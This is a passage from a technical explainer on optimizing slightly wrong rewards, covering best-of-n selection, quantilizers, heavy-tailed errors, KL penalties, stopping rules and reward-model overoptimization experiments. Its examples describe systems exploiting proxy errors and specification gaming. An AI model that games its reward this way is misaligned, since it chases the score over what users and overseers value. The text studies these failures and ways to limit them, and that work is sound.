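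The most harm the error can do grows in proportion to the number of options searched, so a designer who can tolerate an overestimate of r can search up to r/c options, where c is the model's average error. Cutting the average error to a tenth permits ten times as many options. But training can produce a policy that often does what the starting policy would have done once in a trillion tries, and the average error would then have to be tiny to keep the overestimate within r.

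The result is very different if no option's score is off by more than ε. Compare the option that the system picks with the truly best of the n it has drawn:

true value of the pick ≥ its score − ε ≥ score of the best option − ε ≥ true value of the best option − 2ε

The middle step holds because the system picked the option with the highest score. The loss is at most 2ε, however many options there are. If 0.012 were the assistant's maximum error on any offer instead of its average error, the user would never lose more than 0.024.

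A slightly wrong reward is therefore safe to optimize hard if its error is small everywhere, but may not be if the error is small only on average. Hong and colleagues' positive theorem can guarantee a small error everywhere. Suppose the value of each option is the unknown parameter multiplied by some feature of the option that never exceeds 1. If the theorem limits the error in the parameter to 0.2, it also limits the error for every option to 0.2, and the loss to 0.4. The theorem needs such a strong condition partly because it derives a reward that is accurate everywhere from a behavioral model that is accurate only on average over the situations a person meets. Like this limit on the loss, the STARC bound on regret does not depend on how hard a system searches.

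An overrated option does harm only if it scores highest. If the traps in the example scored 0.95 instead of 2, the assistant would accept a trap less than 1 percent of the time at any n, and further search would eventually make this rarer because it would find more ordinary offers that score above 0.95. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) similarly treats best-of-n selection as a competition between the highest-scoring correct and incorrect answers. If scores are normally distributed, an incorrect answer can score highest when incorrect answers' scores vary more than those of correct answers.

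Suppose correct and incorrect answers are equally common. Correct answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect ones score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2. Above a score of 2, there are as many correct answers as incorrect ones. Above 6, incorrect answers outnumber correct ones by more than 4,000 to 1, even though a correct answer typically scores higher.

### Capping how much more likely an option can become

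If the danger comes from making a bad option many times more likely, a designer can limit that increase directly. Jessica Taylor's quantilization does this by drawing an action from the top-scoring fraction f of a trusted distribution. That distribution might be the actions open to a person, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, describes the guarantee in its announcement *New paper* (2015). Whatever hidden harms the actions have, a quantilizer with f = 0.1 causes at most ten times the expected harm of following the trusted distribution, and one with f = 0.01 at most a hundred times. Among all rules with this guarantee, quantilization achieves the highest expected score.

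In the example, a quantilizer with f = 0.1 accepts a trap 1 percent of the time and averages a true value of 0.84. Best-of-10, which also raises no offer's probability more than tenfold, averages 0.80. With f = 0.01, the quantilizer's average falls to −0.10, and with f = 0.001 it accepts only traps. Demski and Garrabrant object that lowering f seems to improve performance while it increases the risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. In the example, lowering f from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the average score from 0.96 to 1.10 even though the average true value falls. They also ask where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its average error.

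The cap limits good actions too. If one action in a million would cure a disease, a quantilizer with f = 0.1 has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of taking it, however high its score. The cap also weakens when a system makes many choices in a row. Six separate choices with f = 0.1 can make one particular sequence of actions a million times as likely as before. Taylor found that quantilizers behave poorly in such repeated games, and also when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. In the second case, the trusted distribution may do no net harm only because its benefits offset its harms, and a quantilizer may multiply the harms without multiplying the benefits.

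Carey (2019) worked out which kinds of error the guarantee covers in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* The c/f limit on the overestimate holds if the score never underrates an action. In the example with f = 0.1, it guarantees a true value of at least 0.96 − 0.12 = 0.84, which is exactly the actual value. A version of the guarantee still holds if the score underrates actions by a limited amount. Without such a limit, hidden benefits in some actions can cancel hidden harms in others, so a small average error doesn't guarantee anything, and only plain imitation of the demonstrations has any guarantee. If instead the score can overrate any single action only by a limited amount, either imitation or full optimization has the best guarantee, and a quantilizer's is worse than both.

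Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games, using human demonstrations as the trusted distribution. In the first, a car was supposed to reach a finish line, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In the second, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. In the third, a pinball game, the proxy was the score, and the designer disapproved of trapping the ball between two bumpers. Systems that maximized the proxy exploited it in all three games, and quantilizers outperformed them.

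Quantilizers clearly beat imitation only in the hopping game, at f = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game to which the guarantee applied. The guarantee assumes exact access to the trusted distribution, but Carey's quantilizers had to learn it from a few hundred to a few thousand recorded games.

### When errors have no upper limit

When n is very large, the limit of n · c allows almost any loss, and the outcome depends on how quickly extreme values and extreme errors become rare (the tails of their distributions). El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied this with a simple model in which the score is the true value plus an independent error, and the system selects options whose score exceeds a threshold, which it then raises.

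Let true values again be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the error follow an exponential distribution with an average of 0.1. An option of true value g passes a high threshold m if its error exceeds m − g, which happens with probability e^(−10(m − g)). An option worth 1 is therefore e¹⁰ times as likely to pass as a worthless one, however high the threshold is. This is the weak case, in which the average true value of the selected options stays at 0.90 as the threshold rises.

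A power law produces extreme errors more often. Suppose an error exceeds x with probability (0.01/x)^2.5 for any x above 0.01. The average error is only 0.017. At a threshold of 10, a worthless option needs an error of at least 10 and a perfect one needs an error of at least 9. The perfect option is only 1.3 times as likely to pass, so true value hardly affects which options do. The average true value is 0.98 among the top 0.7 percent by score, 0.71 among the top 15 in a million, and 0.52 among the top 4 in 100 million, which is barely better than a random pick.

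El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a strong Goodhart effect because more selection reduces the true value. Under the later definitions of Majka and El-Mhamdi it is still weak, since the true value falls back to the average rather than to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a cautionary rule from such cases: a score with a correlation of 0.99 to the true value may not justify selecting fewer than the top 14 percent, and selecting the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is rough, since the power-law example has a correlation of 0.9987, for which the rule would limit selection to the top 5 percent, but the true value peaks at a little over 1 percent.

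If true values also follow a power law, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. When extremely good options are more common than extreme errors, most of the highest-scoring options are good, and stronger selection gives better results. If extreme errors are more common, selection eventually backfires, though possibly only once it is much stronger. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, harm began only when selecting the top one in four million options.

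In the benign case, the true values and the errors are both normally distributed. If the errors have a tenth of the spread of the true values, even the correlation between estimated and true value among the selected options stays substantial until selection is stricter than one in 10²¹.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) translates such results into rates for best-of-n selection. With power-law errors, the average true value eventually falls back to that of a random pick, and the heavier the tail, the fewer samples this takes. With normal errors, the average true value keeps improving, but very slowly. If answers are either right or wrong and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the formula's leading term implies that going from a thousand samples to a million makes wrong answers only about five times rarer.

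### Errors that favor bad options

All these results assume that the error is independent of the true value. The error from a human bias is unlikely to be independent, because a bias makes particular kinds of option look better than they are. In the first example, the traps are both the worst offers and the most overrated.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, but extreme errors are more common the worse an option is. As selection gets stricter, the true value of the selected options falls without limit. A developer who measured only the average and variance of the errors would see no difference between the errors on good options and those on bad ones.

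Majka and El-Mhamdi give a strong case by their own definition. True values can't be negative and average 1, and large errors occur mostly at low true values. When the score has to exceed a threshold m that is large compared with the smallest possible error η, the average true value of the selected options is about

(η/m)^(b − 1)

where a higher b means a lighter tail. With η = 1 and m = 10, the average is 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.0001 for b = 5. A lighter tail makes the outcome worse here, because an error of a given size then points more strongly to a low true value.

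Even when errors are normally distributed, selecting for higher scores can lower the expected true value if the errors depend on the true values. Majka and El-Mhamdi find that this does not happen as long as true values vary more than errors do. By their formula, if true values have a variance of 1, errors have a variance of 4 and the covariance between them is −1.5, each additional unit of score lowers the expected true value by a quarter of a unit.

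In a simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the error comes from modeling a person wrongly. A recommender shows a user 100 items in a row, each represented by a number. The user's taste drifts toward the items already seen, and after each item the user says whether they would like a higher or a lower number. The designers simulate the user to choose the size of the recommender's adjustments. They know the user's original taste but give it ten times too much weight relative to the items already seen, so they underestimate how addictive the content is.

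Simulated and actual satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8 across randomly drawn settings, but this gave no protection against strong selection. Out of 100,000 settings, the one that looked best in the simulation scored 986 in actual satisfaction, less than 2 percent of the 56,539 that the best setting achieved. The error was tenfold, so the simulation doesn't show what a small error would do.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) conclude in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimization becomes harmful, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit on optimization as a matter of principle. The tail results support the first claim, because the outcome depends on errors too rare to appear in ordinary tests. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* offers a criterion for estimating, from the scores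 alone, the risk of drawing too many samples, but its stopping method is meant for cases where the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Maier and colleagues also consider the strong case the plausible default because they think milder outcomes require narrow conditions, but the theorems don't show this. The strong case also requires large errors to fall on bad options, and if no error exceeds ε, the loss can't exceed 2ε.

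### Why a penalty for change may not help

Developers who train language models on human feedback usually penalize KL divergence from the starting model, hoping to keep the model to outputs that the reward scores accurately. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can fail completely if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, that is, if extreme errors become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution.

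The reason is that KL divergence charges very little for rare behavior. Suppose an answer from the starting model scores above t with a probability of 1/t³. A new policy could copy the starting model 99 percent of the time and otherwise give answers that score above 1,000. This raises the average score by more than 10 at a KL divergence of

0.01 · log(0.01/10⁻⁹) + 0.99 · log 0.99 ≈ 0.15

The policy could also give an answer that scores above a million once in every 100,000 answers. The gain is at least as large, and the divergence falls to 0.0003. By making such answers rarer and their scores higher, a policy can reach any average score with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If scores instead followed an exponential distribution with an average of 1, a gain of 10 would require a divergence of at least 7.6.

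Such a policy hardly differs from the starting model, so its average true value is about the same. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, although the term describes optimization that achieves nothing. The outcome is a catastrophe in the ordinary sense only if the rare answers do enormous harm.

Training may not find these policies, since others also score highly. If the penalty has a fixed weight, Kwa and colleagues think score and divergence are more likely to both keep growing, in which case the true value may grow too. They expect worse results when developers hold the divergence at a fixed level, as some do. A policy that already exploits errors can then raise its score most easily by making the exploits more extreme and letting the quality of its other answers decline.

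Best-of-n selection is less exposed, because it can't make a one-in-a-trillion answer more than n times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that for a broad class of heavy tails, which excludes power laws, the score best-of-n can reach grows no faster than a power of log n. This bound limits score inflation, but not how bad the chosen answers are.

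With light-tailed, independent errors, the penalty works well. Since the score is the true value plus the error, the factor exp(score / weight) by which the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability splits into exp(true value / weight) and exp(error / weight). If the two are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of true values, and the policy does as well as it would with a perfect reward and the same weight. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the true value then grows without limit as the penalty weakens. (They state this for all light tails, but it requires errors that become rare faster than exponentially. With exponential errors, a weak enough penalty leaves no best policy, because the score can always be pushed higher.)

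To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized. They scored 30,000 random strings and 16,000 strings written by a language model. The scores looked roughly normal, apart from one ambiguous result on random text. A targeted search for high-scoring strings found nothing dangerous. Using the best string it found 1 percent of the time would have raised the average score by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, so it can't rule out rare extremes. A light-tailed score also suggests but doesn't prove that the error is light-tailed.

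These findings make the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured puzzling, since light tails and independence together should prevent it. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails. In their example, errors are normally distributed and average zero at every level of true value, but occur only for middling options. The highest scores then go to mediocre options with large errors, and as selection gets stricter, the average true value returns to that of a random pick. A judge who recognizes excellent and terrible work but is erratic about everything in between would produce this pattern.

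Capping the reward would rule out catastrophic Goodhart, since a bounded score has no heavy tail. But it can create a new error if the true stakes are unbounded. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed, and a trading system with a capped reward may get the same penalty for a huge loss as for a large one, which leaves it no incentive to avoid the huge one in particular.

### Feedback that misleads in a few situations

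More feedback seems an obvious remedy when only a few situations are affected. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, calculates how much a learner would need. People compare pairs of actions, and in a share p of situations their answers are biased. There are two possible worlds, which differ only in which action is better in those situations. With n questions, any learner's expected loss in the less favorable world is at least

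(S/4) · exp(−n · p · κ), where κ = 4δ · atanh(2δ)

Here S is the value at stake in the affected situations, and δ is how far the answers are from an even split. If 1 percent of situations are affected and the answers split 60 to 40, δ is 0.1 and κ is 0.081. After a thousand questions, the loss is still at least 11 percent of S, and reducing it below 1 percent takes at least about 4,000 questions.

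As the extra information, Gaikwad proposes an oracle that flags the affected situations. The learner can then ask people only about those situations and go with the majority answer. About 230 answers are enough to bring the loss down to 1 percent, although the learner has to look through some 23,000 situations to find that many flagged ones. The oracle therefore reduces the number of human answers needed. But Gaikwad counts every situation the learner looks through as a query, and by that count the number needed still grows in proportion to 1/(p · δ²), as it does without the oracle.

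The proof has a gap, however. In one of the paper's two worlds, action A is better and people pick it 60 percent of the time. In the other, action B is better and people pick it only 40 percent of the time, so they pick A 60 percent of the time in both worlds. No number of answers is enough to distinguish the worlds, even with a flag, and the loss doesn't shrink as n grows. The formula is correct only if people pick the better action more often than not in both worlds, which would make their answers weak but not misleading evidence. The two worlds have the same ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found between a person who wants something and a perverse one who wants the opposite.

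A system can learn from misleading answers only if it knows where they are biased and in which direction. In the first example, it would have to know that users overrate offers with large delayed costs. It could find this out by asking users again twenty days after they accept.

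## Optimizing a wrong reward harder and harder in small simulated worlds

Unlike best-of-n selection, which picks one option and leaves everything else as it was, reinforcement learning gradually changes a whole policy. These changes interact, because what a system does in one situation affects which situations it meets later. Karwowski and colleagues worked out how optimizing a wrong reward can turn from helpful to harmful in this setting, and measured how often it does in worlds small enough to calculate every policy's true value.

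### Policies as points in a polytope

A policy's value is a complicated function of its action probabilities, since a change in one state alters how often the system reaches the others. Karwowski and colleagues therefore describe each policy by its occupancy measure, which lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later occasions discounted:

η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ · P(the system is in state s at step t and takes action a)

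The policy's value under any reward R is then a weighted sum:

J(R) = Σ R(s, a) · η(s, a)

A list of numbers is the occupancy measure of a policy only if no entry is negative and the visits to each state equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted arrivals. These conditions are linear, so the lists that meet them form a polytope, a flat-sided shape like a polygon but usually with more dimensions. Its corners correspond to policies that always take the same action in the same state. On each outer face, policies never take a particular action in a particular state.

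Each reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's value depends only on how far the policy lies in that direction. Two rewards that point in the same direction therefore give the same ranking of policies. Karwowski and colleagues measure error by the angle between the two directions. This angle and the STARC distance can each be computed from the other, since the distance is the sine of half the angle.

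### How an improvement turns into a loss

Suppose an assistant decides how often its user goes to the gym in the morning and how often they stay up late watching a series. On reflection, the user values a gym session at 3 and a late night at −1. The assistant infers the correct value for the gym, but it infers that a late night is worth +1 because it has often seen the user stay up late. The possible policies form a square, with the probability of going to the gym on one axis and the probability of a late night on the other.

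The assistant starts in the middle of the square, where a coin toss settles each decision and the true value is 1. Steepest ascent changes the policy in whichever direction raises the inferred reward fastest, which here adds 0.01 to the probability of a late night for every 0.03 it adds to the probability of going to the gym. Each step of this size raises the true value by 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08. The policy reaches the edge of the square when the user goes to the gym every morning and stays up late two nights in three, and the true value is then 2.33. Only more late nights can now raise the inferred reward, so the assistant moves along the edge to the corner, where the user stays up late every night and the true value has fallen to 2. The best policy, with the gym every morning and no late nights, is worth 3.

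In general, if the two rewards are less than 90 degrees apart and training starts inside the polytope, the true value rises until the policy reaches a face. The policy then moves along the face in the direction that still raises the inferred reward. The true value can fall there only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the inferred reward and the perpendicular to the face. In the example, these angles are 37 and 18 degrees.

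Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the gain in inferred reward per unit of change in the policy never increases along the path. Later parts of the path run at a wider angle to the inferred reward and are therefore more likely to lower the true reward, which is why the harm tends to come late.

Their own example has two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. They trained policies on two proxy rewards, one of which lies exactly halfway between the true reward and the other proxy.

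| Reward | First state, action A | First state, action B | Second state, action A | Second state, action B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.170 | 0.228 | 0.538 | 0.064 |
| Nearer proxy | 0.248 | 0.196 | 0.467 | 0.089 |
| Farther proxy | 0.325 | 0.165 | 0.396 | 0.114 |

In the second state, action A is best under all three rewards. In the first state, the true reward favors B. The nearer proxy pays slightly more for A there, but not enough to outweigh the better prospects that B brings, so training ends at the right corner of the polytope. The farther proxy pays almost twice as much for A as for B. Training on it raises the true value at first, then reaches the edge and turns toward the corner where the system takes A in both states. (The tables in Karwowski and colleagues give this order of distances, although their main text reverses it.)

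The final outcome therefore doesn't worsen in proportion to the error. An error below some threshold leaves the best policy unchanged, but one just above it sends the system to a different corner.

### A drop in one run out of five

To find out how common such drops are, Karwowski and colleagues generated four kinds of worlds: open grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff that the system could slip over, worlds with random connections between up to 512 states, and branching trees. The discount factor ranged from 0.5 to 0.99.

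In each world, they drew two random reward functions and set a random share of the entries to zero. One served as the true reward. They made ten proxies by mixing the two in different proportions:

proxy = (1 − t) · true reward + t · other reward, with t between 0 and 1

They optimized each proxy at 27 strengths, using the Boltzmann formula and a related method that adds a bonus for random choices. Measured by β in the Boltzmann formula, the strengths ranged from about 0.2, close to random behavior, to about 100. The two methods gave similar results. In 19.3 percent of 30,400 runs, the true value under the strongest optimization was below its peak under weaker optimization.

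Most of the drops were small. In follow-up tests on random worlds, the average drop, counting runs with no drop as zero, was at most about 3 percent of the range between the best and worst policies. Drops were larger and began earlier when the proxy was farther from the true reward. They were slightly smaller for short-sighted agents, and the number of states made no significant difference.

The 19.3 percent figure doesn't measure how often a slightly wrong reward backfires, because many of the proxies were badly wrong. Two random rewards with many entries are nearly at right angles, so if they are equally long, a mix of 90 percent true reward and 10 percent the other is about 6 degrees from the true reward, while an equal mix is 45 degrees away. The figure also counts drops from the peak, which differ from regret. A proxy unrelated to the true reward may never achieve much, but the run still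 counts as a success if its true value doesn't fall.

The main limitation for value learning is that the errors were random rather than the result of a wrong model of a person. Suppose a policy passes through 100 states and the inferred reward is off by 0.1 in each. If the signs are random, the errors typically add up to about 1, but if a bias makes them all positive, they add up to 10. A learner that misjudges how short-sighted a person is makes biased errors, since it overrates everything with delayed harms. The experiment therefore supports the geometric explanation, but its frequencies may not carry over to errors about human rationality.

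Real training may also follow a different path. Karwowski and colleagues expect most methods to approximate steepest ascent in the space of occupancy measures. In a discussion of their summary post, one reader objected that reinforcement learning on language models is probably very unlike this.

### Stopping before the turn

The geometry suggests a way to avoid the drop. Suppose the designers know that the true reward is at most an angle θ from the inferred one. A change of policy is safe for every such reward as long as its direction is within 90° − θ of the inferred reward. Training should therefore stop before the first step for which

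(gain in inferred reward) / (change in occupancy measure) < sin θ · (length of the inferred reward)

In symbols, with R₁ for the inferred reward, π₁, π₂, … for the policies along the path and M for the projection onto the space of the polytope:

[J(R₁, πᵢ₊₁) − J(R₁, πᵢ)] / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin θ · ‖M R₁‖

The length of the projected reward is the most that any policy change could gain per unit of distance, so the rule compares each step's rate of gain with that maximum. A quantilizer also limits optimization, but it caps how much more likely an option can become, whereas this rule depends on the direction in which the policy changes.

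In the late-nights example, θ is 37 degrees and its sine is 0.6. The first stretch gains inferred reward at the maximum rate. The stretch along the edge gains it at only 32 percent of that rate, which is less than 60 percent, so the assistant stops at a true value of 2.33 instead of going on to 2.

If the bound on the angle is correct, the true value can't fall at any step before the stop. If the gain per unit of change also never increases along the path, the chosen policy has the best worst-case value of any policy on the path. It may still be far from the best policy overall. Karwowski and colleagues derive an upper limit on the remaining regret, but in the example that limit is 3.1 and the actual regret is 0.67.

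The rule eliminated every drop in the simulations, where the researchers could calculate the exact angle because they had generated both rewards. But it also lost a lot of true value, on average 10 percent in the random worlds, about 20 percent in the trees, 30 percent in open grids and 44 percent in the worlds with a cliff, because it stops as soon as any reward within the angle would fall, even if most would still rise. If late nights really were worth +1 to the user, stopping at the edge would leave them a third of a unit worse off.

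On average, stopping early lost more true reward than it saved. Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line to the runs in which true reward dropped. According to that line, stopping early gave a net benefit only if the drop would otherwise have exceeded about a fifth of the full range, though individual runs varied widely. They recommend the method for cases where avoiding a decline is essential.

If the assumed bound is too small, the protection can disappear. In the example, any bound above 18.4 degrees stops the assistant at the edge. With a bound of 15 degrees, the threshold is 26 percent of the maximum gain, so the assistant continues to the corner as if there were no rule. A bound that is too large only makes training stop sooner than necessary.

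### Where a bound could come from

Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the learning algorithm and the amount of data, or by having experts evaluate policies directly. But the amount of data is a poor guide if the model of the person is wrong. As the gym assistant recorded more mornings, its estimate of the angle would have shrunk toward zero while the true angle stayed the same.

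In favorable cases, the positive theorem of Hong and colleagues could bound the angle between the inferred and true rewards. Suppose the parameters are themselves the rewards, the theorem limits their error to 0.2, and the inferred reward has a length of 1 after projection. The true reward is then within 11.5 degrees of the inferred one, since the sine of 11.5 degrees is 0.2. But the theorem requires a limit on how far the person's behavior departs from the model at the true reward, which the learner doesn't know. Setting that limit would require independent evidence about how people with known goals behave.

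Skalse and Abate prove that, without restrictions on the reward, a learner with a slightly wrong discount rate can't guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees) between the learned and true rewards. Even at 60 degrees, the rule permits only steps that gain at least 87 percent of the maximum. The two rewards may even point in opposite directions, and once the bound exceeds 90 degrees, not even the first step is safe.

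John Wentworth objected in the same discussion that Goodhart's law is about failures of generalization, not approximation. A proxy that is nearly right everywhere is safe to optimize, as the 2ε limit for best-of-n also implies. In his examples, the proxy stops being even roughly right once people optimize for it. The number of dead snakes turned in for a bounty measured progress against snakes until people began farming snakes to collect the bounty.

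One of the researchers replied that such proxies seem close only because people judge them by the situations they usually encounter. The angle gives every state and action equal weight, including those that nobody has visited. Suppose there are 1,000 options, half worth 1 and half worth −1, and a learner reverses the values of 50 good and 50 bad ones that never appear in its data. The angle between the true and inferred rewards is zero over the options in the data but 37 degrees over all 1,000.

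Under this reply the theorem still holds, but the bound is harder to obtain, because a learner would have to know how wrong it is about situations it has no data on. The researcher conceded that many of the quantities are hard to estimate. Another reader who defended the approach said there were some ideas for bounding the angle but did not yet think highly of any of them.

Karwowski and colleagues also describe a procedure that would request information only when needed. The system optimizes until it meets the stopping rule, requests a more accurate reward with a smaller error bound, and continues. If the bounds are always correct and shrink to zero, the procedure ends at the best policy under the true reward. However, the evaluators would have to be free of the bias that misled the learner; a friend who also overrates late nights, for example, would confirm the assistant's mistake.

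### Planning for the worst reward that fits the evidence

The stopping rule only considers policies along one training path. Karwowski and colleagues also propose searching all policies for the one whose value is highest under the least favorable reward within the angle θ. This amounts to maximizing

(component of η along the inferred reward) − tan θ · (component of η perpendicular to it)

The penalty discourages behavior that the inferred reward gives no reason for, and it becomes stricter as the bound on the angle grows. Any local maximum is also the global one, so an optimizer can't get stuck at a worse solution. This method needs the same bound on the angle as the stopping rule. In the example with late nights, if values count from the coin toss, it also picks the same policy as the stopping rule, wherever training begins.

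Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, replace the angle with the evidence itself. Each piece of feedback restricts the rewards a person could have. If someone prefers one route to another, for example, every reward that ranks the routes the other way drops out. The rewards that satisfy all the restrictions form the feasible set. Most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from this set and optimize it as if it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the decision x that minimizes

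the largest loss(r, x) over all rewards r in the feasible set

The designers can also use this minimum to see how much could still go wrong. If the minimum is too high, they must get more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

In the demonstration, a simulated person named Alice values three kinds of items along a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. An algorithm estimates how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left, and the true answer is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the feasible set of rewards still allowed every answer from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm chose the midpoint, 0.20, which can't be wrong by more than 0.82, whereas an arbitrary reward from the set could be wrong by 1.64. The range includes zero, so the feedback wasn't enough to determine which way of driving Alice prefers. The algorithm handles only this kind of comparison, although the principle also applies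 to choosing policies.

One type of feedback in their framework is an upper limit on how much value a person's behavior loses, as in the method of Kim and colleagues. The employee who always takes the short training course (worth 0.90 on reflection, against 7.35 for the long one) illustrates the effect of such a limit. Suppose again that the long course's benefit, which is really 10, could be anything from 0 to 20. The table shows how often the worst-case method would choose the long course for different limits on the employee's loss.

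| Assumed limit on the employee's loss | Possible benefits of the long course | Share of choices for the long course | Guaranteed maximum regret | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fully rational) | 0 to 1.23 | 0% | 0 | 6.45 |
| 1 | 0 to 2.59 | 53% | 0.47 | 3.06 |
| 6.5 | 0 to 10.07 | 88% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| No limit | 0 to 20 | 94% | 0.85 | 0.40 |

The guarantee holds with a limit of 6.5, because the feasible set then includes the true benefit. A limit of 1 excludes the true benefit, and the actual regret is more than six times the guaranteed maximum. Worst-case planning protects against ambiguity among the rewards that a behavioral model allows, but not against a model that rules out the true reward.

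Having no limit works best for this employee because the method then ignores their behavior. But with no limit, someone who took the short course because the long one was worthless to them would lose 0.85 of a possible 0.90.

### Watching a person in several worlds

More varied evidence can shrink the feasible set without stronger assumptions about the person, because a reward component that is invisible in one environment may affect behavior in another. The algorithm in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* chooses to observe a person in the environments that would reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. It guarantees a limit on the loss in the worst available environment, and this limit shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations.

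In maze simulations, a learner that actively chose which mazes to see demonstrated did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that cycled through all the mazes did after 100. It often chose mazes with unreachable goals, where a person who wanders evenly shows that no accessible square is worth more than another. In a test with random environments, a learner that had watched 100 demonstrations in one environment lost 0.24 in the worst of 1,000 unseen environments, compared with 0.13 for one that chose environments actively. The simulated people in these tests behaved exactly as the learner assumed.

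The paper also puts a number on the harm from misjudging how random a person is. It scores policies by reward plus a bonus for randomness, so the size of the rewards matters, unlike in Skalse and Abate's comparison of rankings. By that score, the person's own loss is at most

(actual β / assumed β − 1)² · C

where C depends on the reward and the environments. The loss is quadratic because values change very little near the best policy. Suppose one option is worth 1 more than another and the learner assumes β = 1. If the actual β is 1.1, the person's behavior costs about 0.001 by this score, and if it is 1.2, it costs about 0.004. The learned reward inherits this loss up to a constant factor, and more demonstrations don't remove it. For small mismatches, though, it is tiny. This is a case in which a slightly wrong model of the person does provably little damage, even in the worst environment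 the learner has prepared for.

The same guarantee doesn't cover a wrong discount rate, but a second environment can at least expose one. When exercise brought its benefit after twenty days, the gym assistant inferred a benefit of 10.2. If another activity took the same effort and brought the same benefit after fifteen days, the person would do it about three mornings in four, and the assistant, still assuming a rate of 0.95, would infer a benefit of 13.3. If it knew the two benefits were equal, no reward would fit both observations, so the feasible set would be empty. That would give the assistant a reason to stop optimizing, though it couldn't tell from this alone whether the error was in its discount rate or elsewhere in its model.

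## Reward models and robot planners pushed too far

Karwowski and colleagues drew the errors in their rewards at random. In practice, developers often train a reward model on a limited number of labels. Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of how hard one can optimize against such a model before the results get worse. In place of human judges, they used a "gold" model with 6 billion parameters to compare 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

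If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the average gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

The starting policy scores 0, α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. The best-of-n formula, chosen when data went only up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

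The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. At that point d = α/(2β) and the score is α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the gain falls back to zero. (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but it is the value of d at which the maximum occurs.) If α = 0.8 and β = 0.16, the peak score is 1, at a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples by the usual formula. A better proxy that halved β would double the peak score, but reaching it would take about 200 billion samples. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a score of β · d.

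Larger proxies had a smaller β. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for all of them, so the gold score peaked later and higher with a larger proxy. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. Penalizing KL divergence worked like stopping early and didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

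The amount of data had a less regular effect. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but going through the same 2,000 four times didn't. Above about 2,000 comparisons, more data gave higher gold scores and a smaller decline, but α and β didn't follow a clean formula.

Results on single questions are more erratic than the averages suggest. One question was the riddle of what is full of holes but still holds water. Best-of-10 picked "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 picked a muddled answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score to −0.34. Best-of-30,000 picked an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model is evidently an imperfect judge too, since it scored potholes above a sponge, but its scores count as the truth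 in this experiment.

The reinforcement learning formula also describes methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score and found that the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Longer answers are a common shortcut to high scores, but correcting for length did not prevent the decline.

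### Errors that more labels remove and errors they leave

A reward model can be wrong because it has too few labels or because its designers misunderstand the rater. Suppose a learner assumes that the gym user is Boltzmann-rational and so infers from the user's morning choices a value of −1.35 per session, when the reflective value is +5.75. The standard error, which measures estimation error, falls from 0.25 after 100 choices to 0.025 after 10,000. The model error, which is the gap of 7.1 between the inferred and reflective values, stays the same.

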